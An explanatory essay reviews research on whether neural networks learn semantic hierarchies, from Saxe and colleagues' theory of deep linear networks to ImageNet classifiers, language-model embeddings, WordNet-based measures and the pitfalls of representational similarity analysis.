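Children learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell birds from fish, and neural networks often learn in the same order. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the mathematics of training to show why this happens in a simple kind of network. These deep linear networks have at least two layers of weights and only multiply and add. The extra layer changes how the network learns, which is enough to produce a hierarchy. It doesn't let the network compute anything new, because multiplying the two layers' weights together gives a single layer with the same outputs.

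### Learning one distinction at a time

The network receives an item as input and must output the item's properties. The table below extends one of Saxe and colleagues' examples. All four items share one property, each pair shares another, and each item has one of its own.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
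| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting the properties that any two items have in common gives a matrix of overlaps.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose we assign 1 to the two animals and −1 to the two plants, and multiply this pattern by the matrix. The canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and so does the salmon's. The rows for oak and rose both give −3. The result is the same pattern, three times as large. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor of 3 its eigenvalue. This matrix has four eigenvectors.

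| Pattern (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | What it captures | Eigenvalue | Strength *s* | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | what all four have in common | 7 | 2.65 | 2.1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | animals against plants | 3 | 1.73 | 3.0 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | oak against rose | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

Each pattern over the items goes with a pattern over the properties. The animal-plant pattern, for instance, goes with moving and not having roots. Saxe and colleagues call each such pair a mode and measure its strength by its singular value, *s*, which here is the square root of the eigenvalue. The last column shows how long the network takes to bring each mode from a strength of 0.01 to within 0.01 of *s*. This time is (1/*s*) × ln(*s*/0.01), in units that depend on the learning rate and the number of examples. The network learns to separate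 animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon.

Strong modes come first because the two layers multiply. The network's current strength on a mode, *a*, is in effect a weight in one layer times a weight in the other, and training changes each weight in proportion to the other. While both are tiny, both change slowly, but as they grow they speed each other up. In the same units of time,

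rate of change of *a* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

While *a* is small, it grows roughly exponentially, and faster when *s* is larger. A one-layer network has no such feedback. Each mode's strength changes at the rate *s* − *a*, so every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, after about 0.69 units. The network ends up giving the same answers but doesn't learn them in stages.

Learning in stages also causes temporary mistakes. The network's output for "salmon flies" is the sum of the modes' contributions. The mode shared by all four items contributes 0.25, because one item in four flies. The animal-plant mode adds another 0.25, because one animal in two does. The canary-salmon mode then subtracts 0.5, which brings the total to the correct value of zero. If each mode finished before the next began, the output would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 before falling to zero. In practice the modes overlap,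 so the peak is lower. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, which nobody could have taught them.

To go beyond small examples, they generated data by imitating evolution, with each property passing down the branches of a family tree and occasionally changing. They showed that the broadest forks of such a tree produce the strongest modes, so a deep linear network learns the tree from the top down. The network can learn an intermediate level first if the categories at that level are unusually different from one another, which may help explain why people are quicker to name a robin as a bird than as an animal.

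The result depends on small starting weights, slow learning and inputs that don't resemble one another. The starting weights matter especially for anyone who builds a tree from a network's activations. Networks that start with small weights end up with nearly the same similarities between items, but two that start with large weights can learn to give identical answers while representing the items differently, so the trees built from them can differ too.

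### When attributes cross

Not everything falls into nested categories as animals and plants do. Take four blocks that combine two sizes with two colours, and let the properties be "large", "small", "red" and "blue". Each block shares one property with each of two others and none with the third.

| | Large red | Large blue | Small red | Small blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
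| Large blue | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Small red | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Small blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pattern common to all four blocks has eigenvalue 4. The pattern that separates large blocks from small ones has eigenvalue 2, as does the pattern that separates red from blue, so the network learns size and colour at the same time. The remaining pattern separates the large red and small blue blocks from the other two. Its eigenvalue is 0 because no property distinguishes those pairs, so the network never learns it.

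A clustering program will still draw a tree. If distance is the number of properties on which two blocks differ, four pairs of blocks tie for closest, and the program has to merge one of them first. If it merges two blocks of the same size, the tree splits by size at the top and by colour below. If it merges two of the same colour, the order is reversed. The data don't favour either tree, since both have a cophenetic correlation of 0.5 with the distances, compared with a perfect 1 for the tree of canary, salmon, oak and rose.

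The problem is harder to spot when one attribute is stronger. Suppose the large blocks are also heavy and the small ones light. The eigenvalue for size rises to 4 while the one for colour stays at 2. The network then learns size first, and clustering gives a tree with size at the top and a respectable cophenetic correlation of 0.87. But red and blue aren't kinds of large block. The same colour distinction applies in both branches, whereas the difference between a canary and a salmon doesn't help tell an oak from a rose. Nested data have a separate fine mode for each branch, each with eigenvalue 1 in our example, while the blocks have only one mode below size, a colour mode that both branches share. So a network that learns one distinction before another may not have learned a hierarchy.

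The theory therefore predicts a hierarchy where the data are nested but not where attributes cross. Real data usually mix the two. Saxe and colleagues point out that the distinction between male and female cuts across the whole tree of animals and plants. Such crossings are also common in language. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, model words as combinations of yes-or-no attributes and use this to derive the well-known result that, in vectors representing words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If we describe those four words only by royalty and gender, they have the same overlap matrix as the four blocks. A tree over them has to put one attribute above the other, and neither order is right.

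### Broad categories first in image classifiers

Practical networks aren't linear, but they also seem to learn broad categories first. *Hypernym Bias* followed several image classifiers as they trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It counted a prediction as correct at the broad level if the predicted class and the true class belonged to the same one of three groups: artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) or everything else (80). Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore still counted as correct.

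Three groups are easier to guess than 1,000 classes, so the study also assigned the classes to three random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 passes through the training pictures on the real groups and 64 on the random groups. The relative gap was smaller for finer groups. With the animals alone divided into 18 groups, it took 48 passes on the real groups and 114 on the random ones.

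At the end of training, the network chose the right class for 79% of pictures, the right real group for 97.7% and the right random group for 87.6%. So about 11% of its mistakes put the picture in the wrong real group, compared with 59% for the random groups.

This is good evidence that the groups are not arbitrary for the network, but weaker evidence for WordNet's tree in particular. Animals look more like each other than like furniture, so a tree based on appearance might do just as well, and the comparison with random groups can't rule that out. The study found that WordNet only partly matched the pattern of early confusions.

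The result also doesn't follow directly from Saxe and colleagues' theory. That theory puts the structure in the properties the network has to output and assumes that the inputs don't resemble one another. But an ImageNet classifier's correct outputs are 1 for one class and 0 for the other 999, so no two classes share a property, and an overlap matrix built from the labels alone would give every mode the same strength. The head start for animals therefore has to come from similarities between the pictures.

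That may also explain why the correlation between class distances inside ResNet-50 and distances in WordNet fell later in training. In the study, the correlation rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers around the middle of training, and then declined. Late in training, classifiers that get nearly every training picture right tend towards neural collapse, in which all the pictures of a class gather at one point and these points are equally far apart, so a tree has no closer classes to group together. The researchers trained a larger network until it made almost no mistakes on its training pictures, but it collapsed only partly. Its class averages still showed traces of WordNet's groups at the end, though these had been fading. A tree built halfway through training can therefore fit WordNet better than one built at the end, when the network is more accurate.

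### Hierarchy from word statistics

Language models are closer to Saxe and colleagues' setting, since many words can follow the same context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the training text as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. For example, the column for "The organism that grows roots is" has a 1 for every plant and a 0 for every animal. They subtract each column's average and then break the table into modes like those above. As a model trains to predict the next word, its vectors for words and contexts come to reflect these modes, although it never builds the table.

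They prove that the stronger modes come first if training minimises the squared error, although language models normally minimise a different measure of error. Their theory also assumes that each vector has at least as many entries as there are words in the vocabulary, which is rarely true in practice. Still, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on sentences about organisms learned broad classes before finer ones, as expected. It had learned "animals" and "plants" after 20 passes through the data, and learned finer classes such as "lives in water" between passes 40 and 200.

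But a strong mode needn't be a general concept. In another experiment, each context had only one correct answer, and two of the four answers were correct in many more contexts than the other two. The model separated the two common answers first and the rare ones later. The answers had no hierarchy, so the order came from frequency alone. In ordinary text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single modes usually made no sense to human readers. Recognisable groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months appeared only when they combined the five to seven strongest modes.

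*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces the hierarchy to an even simpler statistic, how often words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart counted nearby pairs of nouns in English Wikipedia and adjusted for how common each noun is. On average, the adjusted figure fell steeply with distance in WordNet. Their fitted curve gives 0.57 for words one step apart, such as bird and animal, 0.17 for two steps and 0.01 for four.

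Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, in effect builds its vectors from the strongest patterns in such a table. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in a regular tree, and decreases with that distance, the strongest patterns split the tree at its top fork and weaker ones split it at lower forks. Take a tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. With the fitted curve, the pattern that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the pattern for each finer split has an eigenvalue of about 1.8. The order is the same as for canary, salmon, oak and rose, though the gap is smaller.

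To test the theory, they drew thousands of fifteen-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted patterns with those in real vectors. Word2vec's vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled controls did, whether words were shuffled within a tree or across the whole vocabulary. So did the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. Its last layer uses these weight vectors to score each possible next word. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model from Meta, but still better than in the controls.

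Word2vec's vectors are only a lookup table and don't answer questions or choose between words, yet they contain the hierarchy. So finding a hierarchy in a language model's output vectors isn't evidence that the model has machinery for using it. Nava and Wyart make the same point about a geometric pattern that Park and colleagues had explained by how models use concepts. Word statistics alone approximately reproduce that pattern, but Nava and Wyart don't show that models lack such machinery. If a model did decide in stages, one would look for it in the middle layers, where the evidence is weakest. But the test there was crude, because the researchers gave the models one isolated name at a time and looked at a single layer.

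Like most tests of this kind, it started from WordNet. It shows that the vectors contain the expected nested structure, but not how much crossed structure they also contain. Nava and Wyart think a word's vector reflects both.

### Learning in order and deciding in order

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained networks on an artificial language with a built-in hierarchy, much as Hillis's team grew viruses with a known family tree. One position in every sentence takes a word from a category of 40, and the rest of the sentence narrows the options to 20 and then to 10. All the words are meaningless, so the networks could learn the categories only from which words occur together.

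A hundred small transformers learned the 40-word category first, then the 20-word categories within it, then the 10-word ones. In one example from early in training, the model ranked all 40 words above every other word but mixed up the subgroups, even though it had never seen most of those 40 in that context. The models learned the categories in the same order when the researchers rearranged the sentences. The categories were nested in every version of the language, so the experiment didn't test whether the stages disappear when categories cross.

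Each of these hundred transformers learned in stages, from coarse categories to fine ones, even though it had only one layer and so couldn't work down the three levels of categories layer by layer. Learning from coarse to fine therefore doesn't show that a network also computes its answer in that order, first identifying "animal" and then "canary".

The deep linear network shows more precisely why the inference fails. After training, its output for a canary is the sum of the modes' contributions, and it computes them all in the same two matrix multiplications. The single-layer network, which learned every mode at once, produces the same outputs.

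We can also test for a tree by intervening on the deep linear network. Its middle layer has a direction that separates animals from plants. Suppose we give the network the canary and reverse its internal state along that direction, leaving the rest unchanged.

| Property | Output for canary | Output with the animal-plant state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 1 |
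| flies | 1 | 0.5 |
| swims | 0 | −0.5 |
| has bark | 0 | 0.5 |
| has petals | 0 | 0.5 |

The canary stops moving and grows roots, as the tree predicts. But a decision tree that had taken the plant branch would no longer distinguish a canary from a salmon. The network still adds in that distinction, so its output describes a plant that can partly fly. The tree's top fork corresponds to something real in the network, but the order of its forks does not. A semantic taxonomy can thus match a network's similarities very well, and even one of its internal states, without describing a sequence of decisions.

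Researchers also have to be careful about the order in which a model learns things, because they often infer it from the model's outputs. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that the last layer, which produces those outputs, is still learning too. They took the internal state of an early version of the language model Pythia after the words "The keys to the cabinet". That version's own last layer gave "is" a higher probability than "are". The last layer from the end of training, applied to the same state, gave "are" the higher probability, so the state already contained the information before the model could express it.

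They also found that WordNet's broad word categories become readable from Pythia's last-layer weights between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. When they trained small models with a faster learning rate for the last layer only, the gap between what the models had learned internally and what appeared in their outputs closed sooner, with little effect on the final quality of their predictions. A timeline of learning based on outputs may therefore partly reflect how fast the last layer learns. This concern applies less to *Hypernym Bias*, which also found WordNet's structure developing in layers before the last.

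That study also tested whether image classifiers identify the broad group before the exact class. If they did, their early layers might already separate animals from artifacts. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of each layer. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the probes picked the right one of three broad groups for 73% of pictures at the first stage of the network, 80% at the second, 88% at the third and 96% at the fourth. In every network tested, accuracy on both the broad groups and the exact classes was highest at the top layer.

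These probes show only what a simple classifier can read from a layer, so they don't rule out some form of staged decision. But they give no sign that the network determines the broad category at an early stage. To show that it does, a researcher would have to find a point where the network has determined the broad category but not yet the fine one, and then show that changing the broad category changes which fine distinctions the later layers use.

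## Comparing image classifiers with human taxonomies

Many studies of concept hierarchies in image classifiers examine a trained network without changing it. Researchers record which classes the network confuses or places close together, then check whether WordNet groups the same classes. The comparison is quick and usually shows some agreement. But classes that WordNet groups together also tend to look alike in photographs. Cats and dogs are both mammals and both furry, so a network that responded only to fur would appear to have learned about mammals.

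### Mistakes that form nested blocks

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. This hypothetical matrix covers 100 pictures from each of four classes.

| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Car" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 12 | 87 |

In 42 of its 44 mistakes, the classifier confuses one animal with the other or one vehicle with the other. If it chose its wrong answers at random, only about a third of the mistakes would stay within a group, because each class shares its group with one of the other three. The mistakes form two blocks along the table's diagonal. With more classes, there can be smaller blocks inside the larger ones.

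Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, looked for such blocks in networks trained on ImageNet. They reordered the 1,000 classes so that similar ones were adjacent, and found one large block of natural objects, such as plants and animals, and another of artifacts, such as vehicles. More than 98% of the mistakes fell inside these two blocks, and most fell inside smaller blocks within them. Listing the classes in WordNet's order gave the same grouping, although training had not used the hierarchy.

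The 98% is probably inflated, since the reordering is meant to gather confused classes into blocks. But *Hypernym Bias* fixed its three broad groups in advance, and most of ResNet-50's mistakes still fell within the correct group. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the same tendency without dividing the classes into groups. For each class, they ranked all the others by closeness in WordNet. Late in training, their networks' wrong answers were on average about a quarter of the way down the list, whereas random answers would average about halfway down.

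A classifier can confuse cats with dogs more often than with cars without having any internal state for "animal". Suppose it stores a list of traits for each class and picks the class with the most traits visible in the picture. The list for cat is fur, tail and whiskers, and the list for dog is fur, tail and long snout. The lists for car and truck both include wheels and windows. If a shadow hides a cat's whiskers and makes its face look long, dog scores 3, cat 2 and car 0. The classifier would have to misread nearly everything in the picture to answer "car". Its mistakes therefore stay among the animals, even though it only compares the picture with four separate lists. Fur and a tail distinguish the animals from the vehicles in this example, but neither would do so if the classes included frogs.

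Alsallakh and colleagues found something similar in how GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, recognises strawberries. At one intermediate layer, the four neurons most relevant to the class responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular shape, and none represented "fruit". Pictures of unripe strawberries and black-and-white pictures of strawberries did not activate the neuron for red objects, and the network often misclassified them.

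Removing colour from all the pictures also changed which classes the network confused. Alsallakh and colleagues report that precision for fruit, the share of pictures labelled as a fruit that did show a fruit, fell by 60%. The network now confused food with tableware, cookware, fungi and fishes. Its weights had not changed, so a tree built from confusions reflects both the network and the particular set of pictures.

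They also searched GoogLeNet for neurons that picked out whole WordNet groups. A neuron ranked highly for a group if the lower quartile of its responses to the group's pictures was high compared with the upper quartile of its responses to all other pictures. They found no such neurons for wheeled vehicles in an early layer, but found some in a later one. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose common to pictures of both. No neuron responded much differently to "devices" than to everything else.

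A pattern spread over many neurons could still represent "device", and a search through single neurons would miss it. Even so, GoogLeNet mostly confused classes on the same side of WordNet's broadest division, while some of its neurons responded to both vehicles and mammals, which that division separates.

### Similar meaning and similar appearance

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, examined how much of the agreement between networks and WordNet comes from the photographs. They measured the WordNet similarity and visual similarity of every pair of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The five WordNet measures included the number of links between two classes and the proportion of ancestors they share. Of the five visual measures, two compared pictures pixel by pixel, one approximated how people perceive differences between images, and one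 compared the overall layout of the scenes. The fifth was how often five trained ResNet-32 classifiers confused the two classes.

The WordNet measures ranked the pairs in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89, as expected since they all use the same hierarchy. The visual measures showed little agreement, with an average correlation of 0.17. Brust and Denzler then averaged the measures of each kind and compared the two averages.

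| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| WordNet similarity and visual similarity (all five measures) | 0.23 |
| WordNet similarity and the networks' confusions | 0.39 |
| Visual similarity (without confusions) and the networks' confusions | 0.21 |

Two controls help interpret the 0.23 correlation between WordNet similarity and visual similarity. Shuffling the classes in WordNet eliminated the correlation, so the correct hierarchy does carry some information about appearance. The second control, a measure of only whether two classes are identical, correlated with visual similarity at 0.17. This is easier to beat than it sounds, because only 100 of the 10,000 pairs match a class with itself. Even a visual measure that ranked all 100 at the top would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with this control.

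WordNet predicted the networks' confusions better (0.39) than the visual measures did, which Brust and Denzler attribute to the networks' ability to abstract from visual input. If they are right, this is some evidence that a network learns categories beyond appearance. However, their visual measures were crude. They note that shifting a picture by one pixel can significantly change its pixel-by-pixel distance from other pictures. A better visual measure might predict the confusions as well as WordNet does. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pairs of classes that look equally alike but are different distances apart in WordNet.

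Pairs of classes that are close in meaning but not in appearance, or the reverse, are especially useful for comparing classifiers with human taxonomies. In Brust and Denzler's study, meaning and appearance disagreed most clearly for forests and forest animals, which are far apart in WordNet but are often pictured with similar trees. Conversely, an orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look very different.

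Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, found more such cases by comparing the patterns in GoogLeNet's outputs with distances in WordNet. These are some of the nearest neighbours of three ImageNet classes.

| Class | Near it in GoogLeNet's outputs | Near it in WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer ball | rugby ball, racket, football helmet | golf ball, baseball, punching bag |
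| Mushroom | bolete, agaric, stinkhorn | cucumber, artichoke, broccoli |
| Red wine | wine bottle, beer glass, goblet | eggnog, espresso, meat loaf |

The mushroom's neighbours in the network are other fungi, while WordNet treats this mushroom as a vegetable. The network places red wine close to the bottles and glasses that hold it. For Egyptian cat, the neighbours in both the network and WordNet are cats. Lu chose these classes as illustrations, so they don't show how often the two kinds of similarity differ. Where they do differ, the network's neighbours are things one would expect to see in similar pictures.

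Some disagreements between classifiers and WordNet come from problems in WordNet or the dataset. Alsallakh and colleagues found that ImageNet includes pairs of identical classes from different branches of WordNet, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". It also includes pairs in which one class is part of the other, such as wing and airplane. These problems affected about 5% of classes. If a network confuses wing with airplane, that is little evidence about whether it has a hierarchy.

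### Measuring depth from the final layer

*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) introduced Similarity Depth, a measure intended to capture in a single number how specific a network's categories are. It can be computed for a trained classifier without any images. The method takes the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class, and measures how closely each pair points in the same direction. It then links the classes into a single tree by choosing the strongest links that form no loops (a maximum spanning tree). Some versions first divide the classes into clusters and build a tree for each.

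For each link, the program looks up the two classes in WordNet and finds their most specific shared ancestor. The depth of that ancestor is its level in WordNet, counting the most general concept, "entity", as 1. Similarity Depth is the average over all the links:

Similarity Depth = (sum of shared-ancestor depths over all links) / (number of links)

For example, golden retriever and garbage truck share the ancestors "entity", "physical entity", "object" and "whole", so a link between them scores 4. Garbage truck and coral reef share only the first three, so their link scores 3. Golden retriever and malamute share every ancestor down to "dog", at level 14, so their link scores 14. A tree made of these three links has a Similarity Depth of (4 + 3 + 14) / 3 = 7.

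Filus and colleagues trained eight networks on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. Some were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and others were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another. They also tested two networks trained without class labels. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. Neither has a suitable last layer, so Filus and colleagues used the features these two networks extract from pictures. The table gives the results without clustering.

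| Source of the similarities | Similarity Depth |
|---|---|
| WordNet itself (three measures) | 8.52–8.56 |
| CLIP | 7.82 |
| DINOv2 | 7.68 |
| ViT-B | 7.64 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 7.62 |
| Swin | 7.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.34 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.33 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.13 |
| MaxViT | 7.08 |

They conclude that the networks encode specific semantic hierarchies, because levels 7 to 9 of WordNet hold fairly specific concepts, such as "wheeled vehicle" and "vertebrate". But the three-link tree above averages 7 even though two of its links are nonsense, because WordNet's branch for dogs is so deep that one good link makes up for them. The deepest ancestor two reefs could share is "reef", at level 7. The score therefore depends on which classes are in the dataset as well as on the network.

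The study also has no shuffled control or untrained network, so it's unclear what score would arise by chance. It would be well above 1, since even an animal and a truck score 4. The differences between networks are also small. MaxViT's score ranged from 6.68 to 7.43 depending on the clustering method, which is a wider range than the one across the eight classifiers in the table.

The levels in Similarity Depth all come from WordNet, not from the network, because the tree links classes directly to one another and has no inner nodes. One branch of ConvNeXt's tree runs from hunting dog through lion, arctic fox and white wolf to malamute. Each link is visually plausible, but no node represents a broader category such as "mammal" or "carnivore". Other links resemble those that Lu found. MaxViT linked robin to stage, perhaps because both often appear against a similar background, and EfficientNetV2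 linked coral reef to rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs.

DINOv2's score surprised Filus and colleagues because the model was trained without class labels, yet it scored higher than all eight classifiers. This fits the view that much of the agreement with WordNet comes from the pictures themselves, although the comparison is inexact because DINOv2 was measured differently.

### Mistakes that follow a network's own similarities

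Similarity Graph Compliance, the other measure from Filus and colleagues, compares a network with itself. It takes the tree built from the weights and a second tree built in the same way from the network's confusions. Strict compliance is the fraction of links in one tree that also appear in the other:

strict compliance = (links in both trees) / (links in the starting tree)

If the tree built from the weights links cat–dog, dog–bird and bird–plane, and the tree built from the confusions links cat–dog, cat–bird and bird–plane, the trees share two links out of three. Dividing the number of shared links by the total in the confusion tree gives the fraction of the main confusions that one could have predicted from the weights, while dividing by the total in the weight tree gives the fraction of the strongest similarities that lead to confusion. Without clustering, the two trees normally have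 the same number of links, so the two fractions are equal.

A looser version of the score counts a link as present if any path in the other tree connects the two classes. If that tree connects every class, this score is always 1, so it's useful only when clustering has split the tree into pieces. Even then, a high score is easier to get when the pieces are larger.

Filus and colleagues found that networks with greater Similarity Depth had higher compliance, meaning their mistakes more closely followed their own similarities between classes. The relationship was strongest when the researchers derived those similarities from the weights. They interpret this to mean that deeper semantic perception makes errors more predictable. With only eight classifiers, though, something else could be raising both measures. Higher accuracy is one candidate, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because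 Filus and Żarski found that networks with similar accuracy could differ in how well their mistakes matched their weights.

Some compliance follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. Leaving out the constants, the gap between two class scores is

score(cat) − score(dog) = (*w*cat − *w*dog) · *h*

If the two weight vectors are nearly equal, the classes' scores are close for any ordinary picture, and a slight change in *h* can reverse their order. So classes with similar weights should often be confused, whether or not the network has a wider category containing both. High compliance helps predict a network's mistakes and links the similarities to the outputs, but a network can have high compliance without a state for "mammal".

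Filus and Żarski followed six networks through training and compared all pairwise similarities, not just the strongest links. Agreement between the weights and WordNet rose quickly in the first epochs (passes through the training pictures), dipped slightly and then levelled off. This resembles the rise and fall that *Hypernym Bias* found inside ResNet-50. Agreement levelled off sooner in the convolutional networks than in the vision transformers, but ended higher in the transformers. Filus and Żarski suggest that the dip may occur because training pushes the most similar classes apart to avoid mistakes, or because the network learns relations that WordNet's hierarchy leaves out, such as which things are found together.

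The index of agreement is a cosine similarity between two lists of numbers from 0 to 1, and such lists can score highly without agreeing. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have opposite orders but a cosine similarity of 0.71. The absolute level of the index therefore can't be interpreted without a shuffled control, and its changes during training are more informative.

### Extracting a taxonomy and grading it

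A more demanding test is to build a full hierarchy from the network, including its inner nodes, and count how many of its branches appear in WordNet. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues started with a graph that links neurons whose activations rise and fall together. They converted each neuron's place in the graph into a list of numbers and ran agglomerative clustering on the lists. They then matched the clusters to WordNet concepts by the classes they contained, and deleted any cluster without a match.

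They graded the result with the F-score, which is twice the number of branches the two hierarchies share, divided by the total number of branches in both. If each has ten branches and they share five, the F-score is 2 × 5 / 20 = 0.5. The direct score considers only immediate parents. The transitive score also considers more distant ancestors, so placing German shepherd directly under "dog" counts as correct even though WordNet puts "shepherd dog" in between. The table shows the best scores with one of their two methods for converting the graph into numbers.

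| Network | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, transitive | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ResNet trained with the hierarchy | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The untrained network, used as a control, has learned nothing about cats or trucks but still gets a direct score of 0.22 to 0.24, about half what the trained networks get. One likely reason is that the method takes all its names from WordNet and discards whatever doesn't fit. The transitive scores on ImageNet are more convincing because the untrained network gets almost nothing there, so training evidently produces structure that resembles WordNet. However, these are the best results from many combinations of settings, and the same network could score noticeably lower with others.

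Horta and colleagues call the score "semantic adequacy" and argue that a higher score makes a network more transparent, because people can interpret its behaviour in terms they accept. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that is a reason to call the hierarchy plausible. If a network really did group soccer balls with football helmets, an accurate hierarchy that included this group would score lower than a less accurate one that left it out.

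### When similar distances hide different mechanisms

All these comparisons assume that if two systems place the same things close together, they probably work in similar ways. Neuroscientists make much the same assumption when they use representational similarity analysis to compare networks with brains. They show both systems the same pictures, measure the distance between each system's responses to every pair of pictures, and correlate the two sets of distances.

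In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues built networks for which the assumption is false. They trained one copy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. For other copies, they added to every picture one coloured pixel whose position indicated the class. These copies learned to rely only on the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly when it was there and no better than chance without it.

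The researchers then varied where the pixels went. In one version, classes that the ordinary network placed close together also had their pixels close together. This network's distances matched the ordinary network's almost as well as two ordinary networks match each other. The match was much worse when the pixel positions had no relation to the ordinary network's distances, or the opposite relation. This effect of pixel position is evidence against the possibility that all the networks had learned similar representations and only read them differently at the end.

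A further experiment placed the pixels according to a concept hierarchy. It used six categories of pictures, including human faces and animal bodies, that researchers often use to compare networks with brains. Pixels for living things went near the bottom of the picture and those for inanimate things near the top, with humans on one side and animals on the other. The resulting network's distances matched activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, as well as the distances of a network trained on ordinary pictures did. With randomly placed pixels, the match was significantly worse.

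The distances between a network's representations can therefore match a sensible taxonomy even if the network uses only the position of a dot. Real photographs don't contain such dots, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that colours, textures and shapes could have the same effect, because pictures of cats and dogs are likely to be more similar to each other in all of these than either is to pictures of ships. They call this a mimic effect. They don't claim to have found the cue that explains any published match between networks and brains, and they acknowledge that finding such a cue would be hard.

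Dujmović and colleagues also anticipate an objection from people who define a representation as a set of similarities. By that definition, two systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way, so the dot-reading network does represent the hierarchy. They reply that the match disappears when the dots are removed, so even this kind of sameness depends on the test pictures. They add that the definition leaves out what most researchers want to know, such as whether a system recognises an object by its shape or by how its surface reflects light. They still think similarity analysis is useful for choosing between specific hypotheses that each predict their own set of distances.

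*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) makes a related philosophical objection. Different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as corresponding, and the method does not determine which of them matters for recognising objects.

Distances can also give a distorted picture when the data contain no misleading cue. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answers two yes-or-no questions about its input. The easy question can be answered from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one requires a more complicated calculation. The network answered both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

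This network answers an easy question and a hard one equally well, but a clustering program would group its inputs by the easy answer and might miss the hard one entirely. If the easy question were whether a photograph was taken outdoors, and the hard one whether it showed an animal, the resulting hierarchy would have "outdoors" at the top and perhaps no branch for "animal". How high a distinction appears in the hierarchy may therefore reflect how easy it was to learn.

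*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), where these experiments first appeared, traces the bias to several causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variation. The gap narrowed when training began with the hard question. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in more ways than a simple one. For instance, a network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by several methods, which produce different patterns of similarity.

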